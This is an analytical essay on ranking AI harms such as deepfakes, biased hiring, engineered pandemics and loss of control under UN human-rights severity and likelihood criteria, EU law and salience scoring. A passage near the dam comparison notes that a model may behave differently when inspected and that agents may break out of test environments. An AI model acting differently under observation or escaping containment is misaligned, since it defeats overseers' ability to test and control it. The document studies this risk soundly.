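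After a permanent loss of political control there would still be people to restore, but it is unclear what to restore them to. Tromp points out that measuring an impact means comparing people's situation with an earlier one. Assessors of a gold and silver mine in Guatemala struggled to do this because nobody had studied human rights conditions there beforehand. Someone born twenty years after a loss of control would have no earlier situation, and would never have voted in an election that mattered. It is more sensible to compare their life with the one they would otherwise have had, since on a strict reading they would have lost nothing. Counting later victims of pollution already requires this comparison, because a child born beside a poisoned river never had clean water from it. With this comparison, the criteria cover a permanent loss of control, and its scope grows with each generation.

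### Four cases

Suppose a boy uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of a twelve-year-old classmate. The scale is very high, and her age makes it higher, since the Guide asks companies to consider the particular vulnerability of children. The harm may also spread from one right to others. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data, which strangers then use to find and attack someone. The girl might similarly stop going to school. The harm is close to irremediable because platforms can remove the copies they recognise, but nobody can confirm to her that no others remain.

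The scope is one child, or many thousands if the developer treats all such images as a single impact. The Guide has no rule for grouping incidents, so a developer could give the issue a lower priority by splitting it by country or product. It might be fair to group the harms that the same safeguard would prevent, so that every image a better filter would have blocked counts towards the case for building that filter.

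Biased hiring combines scale, scope and irremediability differently. Suppose 500,000 people from an ethnic minority apply for jobs in one country in a year, and most employers there use the same CV-sorting model, which wrongly rejects a fifth of these applicants. The scope is 100,000 people. Most of them lose an interview, which is much less grave than what happened to the girl. But a shared model can raise the scale as well as the scope. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another firm, whereas someone rejected by the same model everywhere may be out of work for years. Compensation can replace lost wages fairly well, provided the applicants ever find out what happened, though it can't give them back the years of experience.

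The bias may also count as a gross abuse, since the Guide's list includes systematic discrimination. Classing an unintended statistical bias with slavery and torture seems odd, but the list does not mention intent, and a model that shuts one group out of work across a whole country is systematic in its effects. A company that classed the bias as a gross abuse would have to give it priority whatever its other ratings.

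Suppose somebody uses a model to help engineer a virus that infects two billion people and kills 1% of them. The scope is two billion if the company counts infections and twenty million if it counts deaths. It should count both separately, because averaging the gravity over everyone infected would make the harm look about as grave as a bad week of flu. The deaths are irremediable, but the institutions that help survivors would probably still exist. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and governments, courts and hospitals survived it.

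Loss of control is irremediable almost by definition, at least for as long as it lasts, since people can't correct or stop the systems. Its scope could be everyone. Its scale is hard to assess, because the outcome could be anything from mass death to a comfortable life in which human decisions no longer count for much. In the girl's case, by contrast, scale is the one criterion nobody would dispute.

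Some of these comparisons are easy. The pandemic is at least as bad as the biased hiring on every criterion, so the company can rank it higher without deciding which criterion matters most. It also ranks above the deepfake, if death is at least as grave as sexual humiliation. A loss of control that killed most people would rank above all three.

In other comparisons the criteria conflict. The deepfake is graver and more permanent than the biased hiring, but the hiring model harms far more people. A comfortable loss of control would affect more people than the pandemic, and more permanently, but nobody would die. The Guiding Principles give no weights for settling such conflicts. Numerical scoring schemes include weights, but somebody has to choose them, and the choice depends partly on whether many small losses can ever outweigh one large one.

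### The equal standing of rights

Ranking the pandemic above the deepfake can look like ranking the right to life above the right to privacy, which human rights law does not permit. In the Vienna Declaration of 1993, which Tromp quotes, governments agreed to treat all human rights "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis". If the severity criteria broke that rule, a company could not both follow them and claim to respect all rights equally.

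The usual reply is that the company ranks impacts on rights, not the rights themselves. In an example from Tromp's study, both trade unions at a tree plantation in Tanzania excluded the 237 contract workers, about 80% of the workforce, from membership. If the harm was moderately grave, Tromp's table rates it "severe". If there had been only five contract workers, the same table would have rated it "moderately severe". The right to join a union has the same standing in both cases. Ranking by the right alone would also be hard, because lawyers broadly agree that some norms of international law allow no exceptions but disagree about which ones.

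This works well for scope and less well for scale. Saying that a death is graver than a lost interview seems close to saying that life matters more than work. A better defence is that a dead person loses every right at once, including the right to work, while the rejected applicant keeps the others. This compares how much each person has lost without ranking the rights themselves. It doesn't help much when the losses are closer in severity, as with a year of unlawful surveillance and a year of wrongful unemployment. For such cases, the Guide's advice to talk to the people whose rights are at risk is probably as good as any.

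Governments can't implement every right at once either. *Priorities and human rights* argues for debating which rights states should implement first, without any major change to the legal structure. A company's ranking also settles only the order of work, but this is less reassuring when the most severe item is a catastrophe, because the company may never get past it. Preventing pandemics, for example, has no clear end point, whereas a developer can finish fixing a hiring model.

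### One measure or two

Some people see a catastrophe as the top of the same measure that covers deepfakes and biased hiring. A table by MIT FutureTech, a research group, shows that such a measure can at least be built. It has five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and ten types, including deaths, financial loss, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. Between 1 and 99 deaths count as "substantial", larger numbers up to a million as "severe", and more than a million, or a threat to humanity's existence, as "catastrophic". Discrimination is graded on the same levels, from noticeable bias to worldwide systemic oppression. The 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used these levels to rate 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to weapons.

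The top level, however, covers harms as different as a financial loss of more than $100 billion, two million deaths and the end of humanity, and the experts had to rate each risk by its worst type of harm. On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming nobody added new safeguards. Because financial loss alone could put a risk in the top level, these ratings do not imply a 10% chance of a million deaths from each.

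Tromp's table reaches its highest rating much sooner. It assigns "catastrophic severity" to any irremediable harm to more than 1,000 people, so the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, gets the same rating as human extinction. That is a fault in the table and doesn't show that extinction is a different kind of harm. Adding rows for a million people, a billion people and everyone would allow finer distinctions.

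A better argument for a difference in kind is that the Guiding Principles assume a company will still be there to work down its list and help repair the harms it failed to prevent. That process can continue even after a terrible disaster. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, for example, clothing brands and trade unions signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety. Extinction would end the process for every other harm on the list as well, and a permanent loss of control might do the same. Nobody could then compensate the girl in the deepfake or correct the hiring model.

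If this is the dividing line, the number of deaths doesn't determine which side a catastrophe falls on. The pandemic that kills twenty million people falls on the ordinary side, because the survivors can still hold inquiries, pay compensation and regulate laboratories. A loss of control could fall on the other side even if nobody dies. The severity criteria can capture this difference as an extreme form of irremediability, but a table that measures catastrophe mainly in deaths will not show it. The generations that would never live fall outside the criteria altogether, and BSR accepts that some important risks may lie beyond the reach of human rights, giving those "not related to people" as an example.

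The disagreement hardly affects a ranking by severity alone, because extinction comes first on either view. It matters more when the company compares a very severe but improbable harm with a milder one that is almost certain. The company may then need to know how much worse extinction is than a pandemic, and the three criteria don't provide a figure.

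## How much a low probability matters

A company that knows how severe each harm would be still has to decide how much weight to give its likelihood. Tromp points out that the 31 principles contain no instruction on this. Practitioners rely instead on the Interpretive Guide, which gives severity so much more weight than likelihood that, on a straightforward reading, an AI catastrophe would be a frontier developer's top priority even if it were extremely unlikely.

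### The passages on probability

Ordinary risk management combines an event's severity with its likelihood, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. The Guide rejects this approach for human rights. Question 37 says that where an impact has a low probability and a high severity, "the former does not offset the latter". Under question 88, a low probability "alone cannot justify" giving less priority to reducing a severe risk. A company that wants to delay should instead ask whether the harm could be put right afterwards. In the checklist at the end of the chapter, companies confirm that any severe potential impact is a priority for action "regardless of its probability".

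Other passages give probability more weight. The Guide's definition of a human rights risk makes severity the "predominant" factor, but allows that probability may help to order potential impacts "in some circumstances", which it does not list. The European Commission gave one in 2013, in guidance for particular industries that Tromp quotes. It said a company should start with the most likely impacts within each level of severity. Across levels, it gave "clear priority" to an impact of high severity and low likelihood. Under this severity-first rule, a company ranks risks by severity and uses likelihood only to order those of similar severity.

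A looser reading is possible. A large enough difference in another factor can still outweigh a predominant one, and the word "alone" leaves room for a low probability to count in combination with something else. For instance, a company might postpone work on a harm that is both very unlikely and easy to compensate. That combination doesn't justify giving extinction a lower priority, since nobody could compensate for it.

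Tromp's case for putting severity first rests on the harm to victims. A woman protests against an oil facility and its security forces torture her. The effects may last for the rest of her life and reach her children, and it is no comfort to her that the company thought this unlikely. A more practical argument is that the people who estimate the probability often have a reason to want a low one. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. When severity comes first, people have less reason to produce a low estimate, because it can't move a severe risk down the list.

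The Guide's rejection of cost-benefit analysis applies only to a company that weighs its own costs of preventing a harm against its own costs of being held to account. For example, a developer may not skip a $50 million safeguard because the lawsuits would probably cost $5 million. The passage doesn't forbid comparing how many people two harms would hurt, or how badly. It also doesn't rule out multiplying harm to people by its probability, though someone who wants to do that still has to answer the rest of question 37.

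### From the text to the top of the list

These passages support a short argument:

1. An AI catastrophe would be as severe as any harm can be.
2. It is a potential impact of a frontier developer's work.
3. A low probability does not, by itself, lower the priority of a severe potential impact.
4. So the developer should address the catastrophe first.

The claim about severity is true of extinction, which comes first on any sensible use of scale, scope and irremediability, but it is less clearly true of other outcomes that people call AI catastrophes. An engineered pandemic that kills twenty million people is far less severe than extinction, and people disagree about how to rate a loss of control in which everyone lives comfortably. These differences matter especially under a severity-first rule, which uses likelihood only to rank risks of similar severity. If the severity levels are very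 fine, no two risks are similar and likelihood never matters. If the levels are coarse, extinction and the pandemic share the top one, and the company starts with the pandemic because it is more likely. The Guide does not settle how wide the levels should be.

A catastrophe is a potential impact if the developer's work could foreseeably lead to it, which is true of at least some forms of loss of control.

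The text is fairly clear on the third claim. The test of remediability measures how far people could recover after a harm, not how much difference a delay in preventing it would make, so it supports the argument less than it seems to, even though a catastrophe is the least remediable harm. A catastrophe that can't happen for another ten years is just as irremediable as one that could happen tomorrow. A developer might lose very little by waiting until next spring to start work on the later one, or might lose a great deal if the safeguard takes nine years to build. To decide whether a delay is legitimate, the developer has to ask how long prevention would take as well as whether anyone could repair the damage.

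If a company ranks potential impacts by severity alone, lowering the probability of the top one never gives it a reason to move on to the next. Under Principle 24, a company deals with its most severe impacts first and then moves on. It is clear when an actual impact has been dealt with, for example when workers have received their back pay. But preventing a potential impact mostly means lowering its probability. If a developer worked for a year and cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, extinction would be just as severe as before, so it would still rank first, as it would even at 1 in 10 million.

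### Three rules compared

An alternative to the severity-first rule is the expected-harm rule, which ranks each risk by the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 million chance comes to 800. The severity-first rule ranks extinction the same in both cases, although the first probability is ten thousand times the second. A compromise is to rank by severity only the risks above some minimum probability, such as 1 in a million a year.

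Suppose a developer has extinction and two other risks on its list. One is a pandemic with a 1 in 100 chance of killing twenty million people, which makes 200,000 expected deaths. The other is a faulty medical chatbot that is certain to kill 1,000 people unless somebody fixes it. All the probabilities are invented and are for the coming year. The table shows where extinction ranks among the three risks under each rule.

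| Rule | If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-first | First | First |
| Expected-harm | First | Last |
| Severity-first above 1 in a million | First | Not ranked |

All three rules agree when the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. They disagree only when the chance is very small. Under the expected-harm rule, extinction ranks below the pandemic once its chance falls to about 1 in 40,000, and below the chatbot at 1 in 8 million. The Guide's special treatment of probability therefore changes the ranking only for people who think catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and they have good reason to object to it.

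In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters, who were the sceptical group, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Roughly, if ten developers shared that risk equally and it were spread evenly over 78 years, each developer's share would be about 1 in 205,000 a year. That is about 39,000 expected deaths a year for each company, which is fewer than for the imaginary pandemic and many more than for the chatbot. Even the sceptics' estimate puts extinction high on a list ranked by expected harm, so much of the disagreement over which rule to use is about whether such estimates mean anything. People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the estimates are guesses will also reject the figure of 39,000.

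The strongest argument for the severity-first rule is that it gives an answer when the odds are unknown, which is when a developer most needs one. To multiply severity by probability, a developer needs an estimate of the probability, and for the worst risks careful people's estimates can differ a thousandfold. The developer also needs to know how much worse one harm is than another, even when the harms have no common unit, such as a death and a sexual deepfake. The severity-first rule requires only that the developer rank the harms by severity.

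But the rule also discards information. A developer with good evidence that one risk was a million times less likely than another would be foolish to ignore it. The developer also can't use either rule to decide which work to do. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction prevents 4 million expected deaths, and halving a 1 in 10 million chance prevents 400. If nobody knows how to reduce the chance, the work prevents none, however high the risk ranks. An engineer choosing between two safeguards needs to know how much each would help, but the Guide's passages on probability concern the risk before anyone has acted to reduce it.

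### Very small chances of very large harms

"Pascal's mugging" is philosophers' name for the worry that tiny chances of vast outcomes might determine all our decisions. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how unlikely he thinks the payment is, then raises the reward until it more than makes up for the odds. Pascal thinks that a rational person maximises expected value, so he gives up the wallet.

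The severity-first rule is more exposed to this than Pascal was. Suppose a stranger emails a developer and threatens to kill everyone on Earth by magic unless it withdraws a product. A developer that uses the expected-harm rule and puts the chance at 1 in a trillion calculates 0.008 expected deaths and ignores the email. The stranger can't raise the stakes much, because there are only about 8 billion people to threaten. Counting future generations would raise the total, but not without limit. Under the severity-first rule, taken literally, the stranger doesn't need to raise the stakes, because extinction is already at the top of the scale and the odds are irrelevant.

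Nobody at a developer would believe the email, but a developer could realistically face a long list of scenarios from serious people, each with a describable route to extinction and each extremely improbable. If there were 200 of them, each with a 1 in 100 billion chance of happening, they would account for 16 expected deaths in total. A developer that applied the severity-first rule strictly would address all 200 before the chatbot that was certain to kill 1,000 people.

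One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Bradley Monton defended this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), partly on the ground that each of us has only one life and can't count on outcomes averaging out. He thought people could reasonably choose different thresholds, and put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such men don't normally worry about. Buffon's threshold would remove a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction from the list, while Monton's would leave it near the top, so the result depends heavily on the number chosen.

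Tromp notes that a probability only makes sense over a stated period, such as a year or the life of a project. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year is about 1 in 365,000 per day, so a company could get below almost any threshold by assessing its risks one day at a time. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 chance of death, if a man faced it every day, would give him about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. Dividing a risk by product or by research team has the same effect as dividing it by days. The sensible response is to fix the period and the grouping before estimating anything, though the company will usually choose them.

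Hayden Wilkinson objects to thresholds of any kind. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), he defends the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a certainty of something modest. His central argument also works for harms. Compare 100 certain deaths with a 99.9% chance of a million deaths. The second prospect is surely worse. Now lower the probability slightly again and multiply the deaths again, and that is worse still. After enough steps the harm is immense and its probability minute, and if every step made things worse, the last prospect is worse than the first. Anyone who rejects this has to find a step at which a sliver of probability matters so much that no increase in the harm, however huge, could make up for it. (They could also deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step, but few people want to do that.)

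Wilkinson's argument is a serious problem for a threshold, which is such a step, but it gives the severity-first rule much less support than it might seem to. The chain works because the harm grows each time the probability falls. Under the severity-first rule, a risk keeps its place in the ranking even if its probability falls by a factor of ten thousand and the harm stays the same. Wilkinson would regard that lower probability as a great improvement. The chain also needs ever larger numbers of victims, so it stops fairly soon on a planet with 8 billion people.

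Someone who still wants to follow the Guide could reply that the emailed threat never gets onto the list, because the developer can't project any route from its product to death by magic. The 200 scenarios all have routes, but giving them high priority need not mean doing much work on each. A scenario with a 1 in 100 billion chance might deserve one afternoon, in which somebody checks that it is that unlikely and writes down why. Two hundred afternoons is less than a year of one person's time. This is a decent reply, although it reintroduces probability as the reason for spending an afternoon on one risk and a decade on another.

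A defender could also appeal to the rule's purpose. The Guide was written with mines, factories and security guards in mind, where a "low probability" might be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000, and it was meant to stop companies from using such figures as an excuse. It seems unlikely that it was meant to cover 1 in 100 billion. On this reading, the rule is about the burden of proof. A developer that wants to demote a severe risk needs better grounds than its own opinion that the risk is remote. Tromp also puts the burden on the company, but his table rates a harm of the highest severity as "critical" at every probability above zero, and a company may drop it only after showing that there is absolutely no chance of it. No developer could show that for any risk worth assessing. A burden that strong evidence could meet would keep most of the rule's value and drop the 200 scenarios.

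### Likelihood in European Union rules

The European Union has since put versions of these ideas into law, and it revised both of the relevant laws in 2026 to reduce the burden on companies. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards govern what large companies disclose. EFRAG, a non-profit that advises the European Commission on reporting, drafted them. Under EFRAG's revised *ESRS 1* (2026), a company judges by its severity whether an actual harm is important enough to report. For a potential harm, the company considers both severity and likelihood, but if the harm is to human rights, "the severity of the impact takes precedence over its likelihood". The revision kept this sentence from the 2023 version.

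For risks to the company's own finances, the same standard combines likelihood with the size of the loss and gives neither precedence. A developer could therefore correctly find, in one report, that loss of control is important as a danger to people but too improbable to mention as a danger to profits. Under the standard, a safeguard lowers the assessed likelihood only if the company has already put it in place and can reasonably assume that it works, so a promise to build better containment before the next model does not lower it.

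According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), companies must use the revised standards from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* listed them as due to enter into force on 10 November 2026. The standards cover only disclosure, so a company that accurately reports a catastrophic risk and then does nothing about it has complied with them.

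The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive does govern conduct, and its Article 9 lets a company prioritise its impacts when it can't deal with all of them at once. *Prioritisation Under the CSDDD*, a guide by the campaign group Frank Bold, stresses that severity and likelihood are the only two criteria. A company can't give a harm lower priority because it has little influence over the supplier responsible. The guide puts severity first for human rights, but it bases this on the Guiding Principles and on OECD guidance of 2018, in which a power plant disaster that could kill many people may take priority over milder, more frequent harms. Article 9 names the two criteria without ranking them, so a company could argue for multiplying severity by likelihood instead, though the argument might not succeed.

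The 2026 amendment, part of the Omnibus I package, kept the two criteria. It added a paragraph that, according to the environmental law charity ClientEarth, stops regulators from penalising companies that have prioritised correctly and acted in that order. Frank Bold reasonably infers that a company can face penalties for getting the order wrong. The correct place for a severe but very improbable risk depends on which of the ranking rules the regulator uses.

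The amendment may affect improbable catastrophes more at an earlier stage, when companies look for risks. A company now starts with a scoping exercise and then investigates in depth the areas where, in the European Parliament's summary, harm is most likely and most severe. If an area has to meet both conditions, an extremely severe but extremely unlikely catastrophe might never be assessed in depth, and so would not be ranked under Article 9. Another new provision lets a company begin with its direct business partners where harms in several areas are "equally likely or equally severe". Taken literally, the "or" would mean that a lethal risk and a trivial one are tied if they are equally likely. Germany read the phrase as requiring both equal likelihood and equal severity, in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the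 Council* (2026).

Under the directive, a company may move on once it has "addressed" an impact. Frank Bold explains that this means taking appropriate measures, even if the impact persists, and that what is appropriate depends on severity, likelihood and what is reasonably available to the company. So a developer that had done everything reasonable about a 1 in 10 million risk could turn to the next item even if the risk remained. This is an improvement on the Guide, under which a catastrophe could remain the top priority forever.

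EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) gives July 2028 as the deadline for national laws and July 2029 as the date from which they apply, so frontier developers have some time to think about the directive. Downstream, it covers distribution, transport and storage but generally not what people do with a product, so a terrorist's misuse of a model would probably fall outside it. A loss of control during a developer's own testing would more plausibly count as part of the company's operations.

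### Mine-waste dams

Mining companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They store the wet waste from crushing ore, called tailings, behind dams that rarely fail but can kill everyone below them when they do. On 25 January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud reached the mine's offices and canteen at lunchtime and killed 270 people. Vale had stopped adding waste to the dam in 2016, and auditors from the German firm TÜV SÜD had certified it as stable the year before it collapsed. A panel of engineers later concluded that the waste had suddenly liquefied and the instruments had given no clear warning.

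Vale did have an estimate of the odds. Reuters reported in February 2019 that an internal document from the previous October put the dam's chance of failure at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the maximum that the company's own guidelines tolerated, and warned that a collapse could kill more than 100 people. Multiplying 1 in 5,000 by 270 deaths gives 0.054 expected deaths a year, or about one every nineteen years. On an expected-harm list, the dam would have come below quite ordinary hazards, such as trucks on the mine's roads. On a severity-first list it would have been at or near the top. This is the kind of case the Guide's authors were thinking of, and their rule does well in it. (Vale's own limit would have done well too, if the company had acted on it in time.)

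The industry's response was the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, which the UN Environment Programme, a mining industry council and a group of investors launched in August 2020. Under the standard, a company sorts its dams into five classes by what a failure would do to the people and places downstream, considering every physically credible failure, whatever its probability. The class then determines how extreme a flood or earthquake the dam must withstand. An operating dam in the lowest class must withstand a flood with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year. For a dam that could kill more than 100 people, the figure is 1 in 10,000.

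This use of severity differs from the Guide's. A company with thirty dams can use the table to find out how safe each one has to be, but not to decide which to repair first. It can stop strengthening a dam once the design meets the requirement for its class, though it must still make any further improvements that are reasonable. The standard also requires human rights due diligence under the Guiding Principles, which has to cover the human rights risks of credible failures. The company therefore has to treat the same collapse both as an engineering case with a numerical design requirement and as a potential impact on the right to life. This combination isn't specific to mining, and an AI developer could sort its models into classes by the worst harm they could credibly do.

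A developer would then have trouble setting a numerical limit. Vale's limit allowed a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of failure for a dam that could kill more than 100 people, or about 0.01 expected deaths a year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an event that kills 8 billion people would mean a limit of roughly 1 in 800 billion a year. Scaling the limit this way may be too strict, but even 1 in 10,000 is far lower than any probability a developer could demonstrate.

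Dam engineers can support a low probability estimate with evidence because dams have failed so often. The engineer Michael Davies (2002) counted two to five major failures a year among about 3,500 tailings dams, or between 1 in 1,750 and 1 in 700 per dam per year. Engineers can adjust that average for a particular dam because they know the main ways dams fail, can test the soil and have decades of rainfall records. Human rights assessors also prefer to start from past events where they can. According to Tromp, when the Danish Institute for Human Rights assessed the food company Nestlé in seven countries, it asked whether each scenario had happened in the previous three years. No global AI catastrophe has ever happened, so assessors cannot use that question to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 50 million.

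A short record without failures is weak evidence that a risk is low. If something has run for n years without failing, a common statistical rule gives 3 divided by n as the highest annual failure rate still reasonably consistent with that record. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 failure-free years, which a few thousand similar dams can supply in a decade. Ten frontier developers with five years each have only 50 years between them, which is consistent with an annual risk per developer as high as 6%. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so last year's safe operation is evidence about earlier systems, not current ones.

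Unlike a dam, a model may also behave differently when it is being inspected, and more years of data would not remove this difference. A developer that runs a million tests without an escape may therefore have learned mainly how the model behaves in tests.

Dam estimates can still be wrong. TÜV SÜD's auditors were wrong about Brumadinho, and nobody has the 10,000 years of rainfall records needed to measure a 1 in 10,000 flood directly. But when a dam fails, other engineers examine the wreckage and correct their methods, which makes the next dam a little safer. AI developers can learn in the same way from smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, because those happen and people survive to count them. But developers have no cases of the last step, from an escape to a disaster that nobody can stop.

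## Salience scores and what they do to rare catastrophes

Companies usually base their human rights reporting and planning on a short list of "salient" issues. To draw up the list, assessors often score each impact for severity and likelihood. The main sources define salience differently, so an improbable catastrophe can be at the top of the list under one definition and missing from it under another.

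### Three definitions

The glossary of the United Nations' Interpretive Guide defines a company's most salient rights as those that "stand out as being most at risk". This could mean either that harm to them is likely or that the harm would be terrible. Question 23 of the Guide, on writing a policy statement, resolves the ambiguity by describing salient rights as those the company is "most likely to have an impact on", such as labour rights for a shoe company, or privacy and freedom of expression for a technology company. By that definition, an engineered pandemic is not salient for an AI developer, because its models are far more likely to leak somebody's personal data. The Guide also recommends a company's own experience as an important indicator of its salient issues, but no developer has experience of a global catastrophe.

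The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework (2017) puts severity first. Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, and the accounting firm Mazars launched it in 2015 as a set of questions for companies that report on human rights. Part A covers the company's commitment and governance. In Part B the company states its salient issues, and in Part C it has to explain how it manages only those issues, so any other issue is largely left out of the report.

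The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Statement of Salient Issues* defines salient issues as the rights at risk of the most severe negative impact. Companies should rank potential impacts mainly by severity and secondarily by likelihood, and keep giving "due attention" to those that are very severe but unlikely. An impact needs "some likelihood" of occurring to be a candidate. A 1 in 100 chance of a pandemic clearly qualifies, and a 1 in a million chance probably does too, since the guidance gives no minimum.

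The Framework's checks for auditors make unusual risks harder to include. An auditor looks for the issues expected from the company's sector, locations and recent troubles, and the company should have a reasonable explanation for any unexpected issue. A shoe company that listed human extinction would have to explain why. A frontier AI developer could cite warnings from its own industry, and if it left extinction out, an auditor might reasonably ask why.

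The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) gives the most formula-like definition: "Severity (scope, scale, remediability) + likelihood = salience." BSR also says that, under the Guiding Principles, companies should begin with the impacts that are "most severe and likely" or that delay would make irremediable. Principle 24 mentions severity and delay but not likelihood. Adding likelihood hardly matters for a shoe company, whose worst labour abuses are also quite likely, but it removes a frontier developer's main textual reason for putting an improbable catastrophe first.

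### Salience and financial materiality

People sometimes confuse salience with financial materiality, a concept investors use. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude for the company. This is close to the expected-harm rule, except that the harm is to the company's finances.

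For an AI developer, a patent dispute with a rival could be material without being salient, and the reverse could be true of sexual deepfakes. At least under the Reporting Framework, a low probability also counts less against an issue's salience than it does against its materiality in the investors' test.

In practice, human rights scoring and business risk scoring tend to mix. BSR uses a five-point scale for human rights impacts because companies commonly use one for business risks and can then enter the results in the same system. This makes people outside the human rights team more likely to read about the issues. But managers who are used to multiplying probability by loss may well do the same with the human rights scores.

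### BSR's sample criteria

BSR's guide of February 2025 includes a sample set of criteria with five levels each. The table gives them in a shortened form.

| Level | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest share of the relevant population | Indirect or minimal harm | Remedy would restore people | 0–10% |
| 2 | Limited share | Indirect or moderate harm | Remedy is likely to restore them | 10–40% |
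| 3 | Majority | Direct or serious harm | Remedy may help to restore them | 40–70% |
| 4 | Larger majority | Lasting harm | Remedy can rarely restore them | 70–90% |
| 5 | A significant part or all | Irreversible harm | Remedy will not restore them | 90–100%, or already happening |

BSR presents this as a starting point and adapts it to each assessment. It also says companies can turn the levels into numbers, but it gives no rule for combining them. The plus sign in its definition of salience may mean only that an assessor should consider severity and likelihood together. But a company with 40 impacts in a spreadsheet will probably want to sort them by a single score, and someone then has to choose a formula.

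### Three harms and several formulas

Suppose a developer scores three harms, using scores invented here for illustration. Users are already making sexual deepfakes of a limited share of the people whose photographs are online, with lasting effects that remedies can rarely undo. A hiring model is already marking down most applicants from one ethnic group, but compensation would probably remedy most of the harm. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that somebody uses a model to start a pandemic that infects two billion people and kills twenty million.

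| Harm | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Likelihood | All four added | Average severity × likelihood | Severity-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16.7 | Second |
| Biased hiring | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 13.3 | Third |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 5 | First |

With the same facts, the pandemic comes first if the developer adds the scores or ranks by severity, and a distant last if it multiplies the scores.

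Adding the scores can also put the pandemic last. If the developer averages the three severity scores and then adds likelihood, a natural reading of BSR's definition, the deepfakes get 8.3, the biased hiring 7.7 and the pandemic 6. Likelihood has a quarter of the weight when all four scores are added separately, but half when the developer averages severity first. Two employees could therefore both say they added severity to likelihood and still produce opposite rankings.

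Multiplying severity by likelihood penalizes rare catastrophes even more. With the highest possible severity and the lowest likelihood, the pandemic scores 5. A certain harm with the lowest severity score for scope, scale and remediability also scores 5, so a 1 in 100 chance of twenty million deaths ties with the certainty that a chatbot will give a few people the wrong opening hours for a library. The pandemic would outrank the deepfakes only if its probability exceeded 70%.

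This result comes from the scores rather than the expected-harm rule. The rule multiplies real quantities, which gives the pandemic 200,000 expected deaths. If the developer expected 50,000 deepfake victims, the pandemic would still rank higher even if each deepfake counted as a death. Multiplying scores gives a different answer because they compress the difference between a few people and two billion into a range from 1 to 5.

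The scores can also rank the pandemic too high. If its chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths would fall to two, but its four scores would not change, and a developer that added them would still put it first. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is almost impossible therefore has as much reason to distrust these scores as someone who worries about one.

### Levels that lump harms together

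No formula can distinguish between harms that have been assigned the same levels. BSR's top level of scale covers any irreversible harm to a person's physical, mental, civic or material well-being, so losing a hand can get the same score as dying. Scope should separate irreversible harm to one person from extinction, but BSR's sample measures scope as a share of "the relevant population", so harm to everyone in a small group can score as high as extinction.

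A medical model built for the twelve patients in a region who have a rare disease would score 5 for scope, scale and remediability if it blinded all twelve, the same as extinction. If the chance of blinding them is 15% and the chance of extinction is 9%, the medical model ranks higher whether the company adds severity and likelihood, multiplies them, or ranks by severity first and uses likelihood to break ties.

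A share also depends on the population the assessor chooses. The victims of deepfakes might be a tiny fraction of all women with photographs online, most of the girls in one class, or, by definition, everyone shown in the images, so the score for scope could be anything from 1 to 5. The United Nations defines scope as the number of people affected. BSR notes that its assessors may use numerical ranges instead of shares, which seems essential for a frontier developer.

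Irreversibility counts twice, because it is the top level of scale and also what remediability measures. Under the sample criteria as worded, a small permanent scar could score 5 on both, while an agonising illness followed by full recovery might score 3 and 1, though most people would rather have the scar. The overlap is partly inherent in the subject, since graver or more widespread impacts are often harder to remedy, according to the United Nations' Guide. For catastrophes, the double counting offsets some of the penalty for low likelihood, but only through an accident of wording. It would be better to decide directly how much likelihood should matter.

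These problems are worst for likelihood. The lowest band runs from 0 to 10%, so it includes both a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in a billion chance, which differ by a factor of 100 million. The other four bands together cover only a tenfold difference. BSR's sample scale would give a 1 both to the dam at Brumadinho, which had an estimated 1 in 5,000 annual chance of failure, and to a dam that failed about every eleven years.

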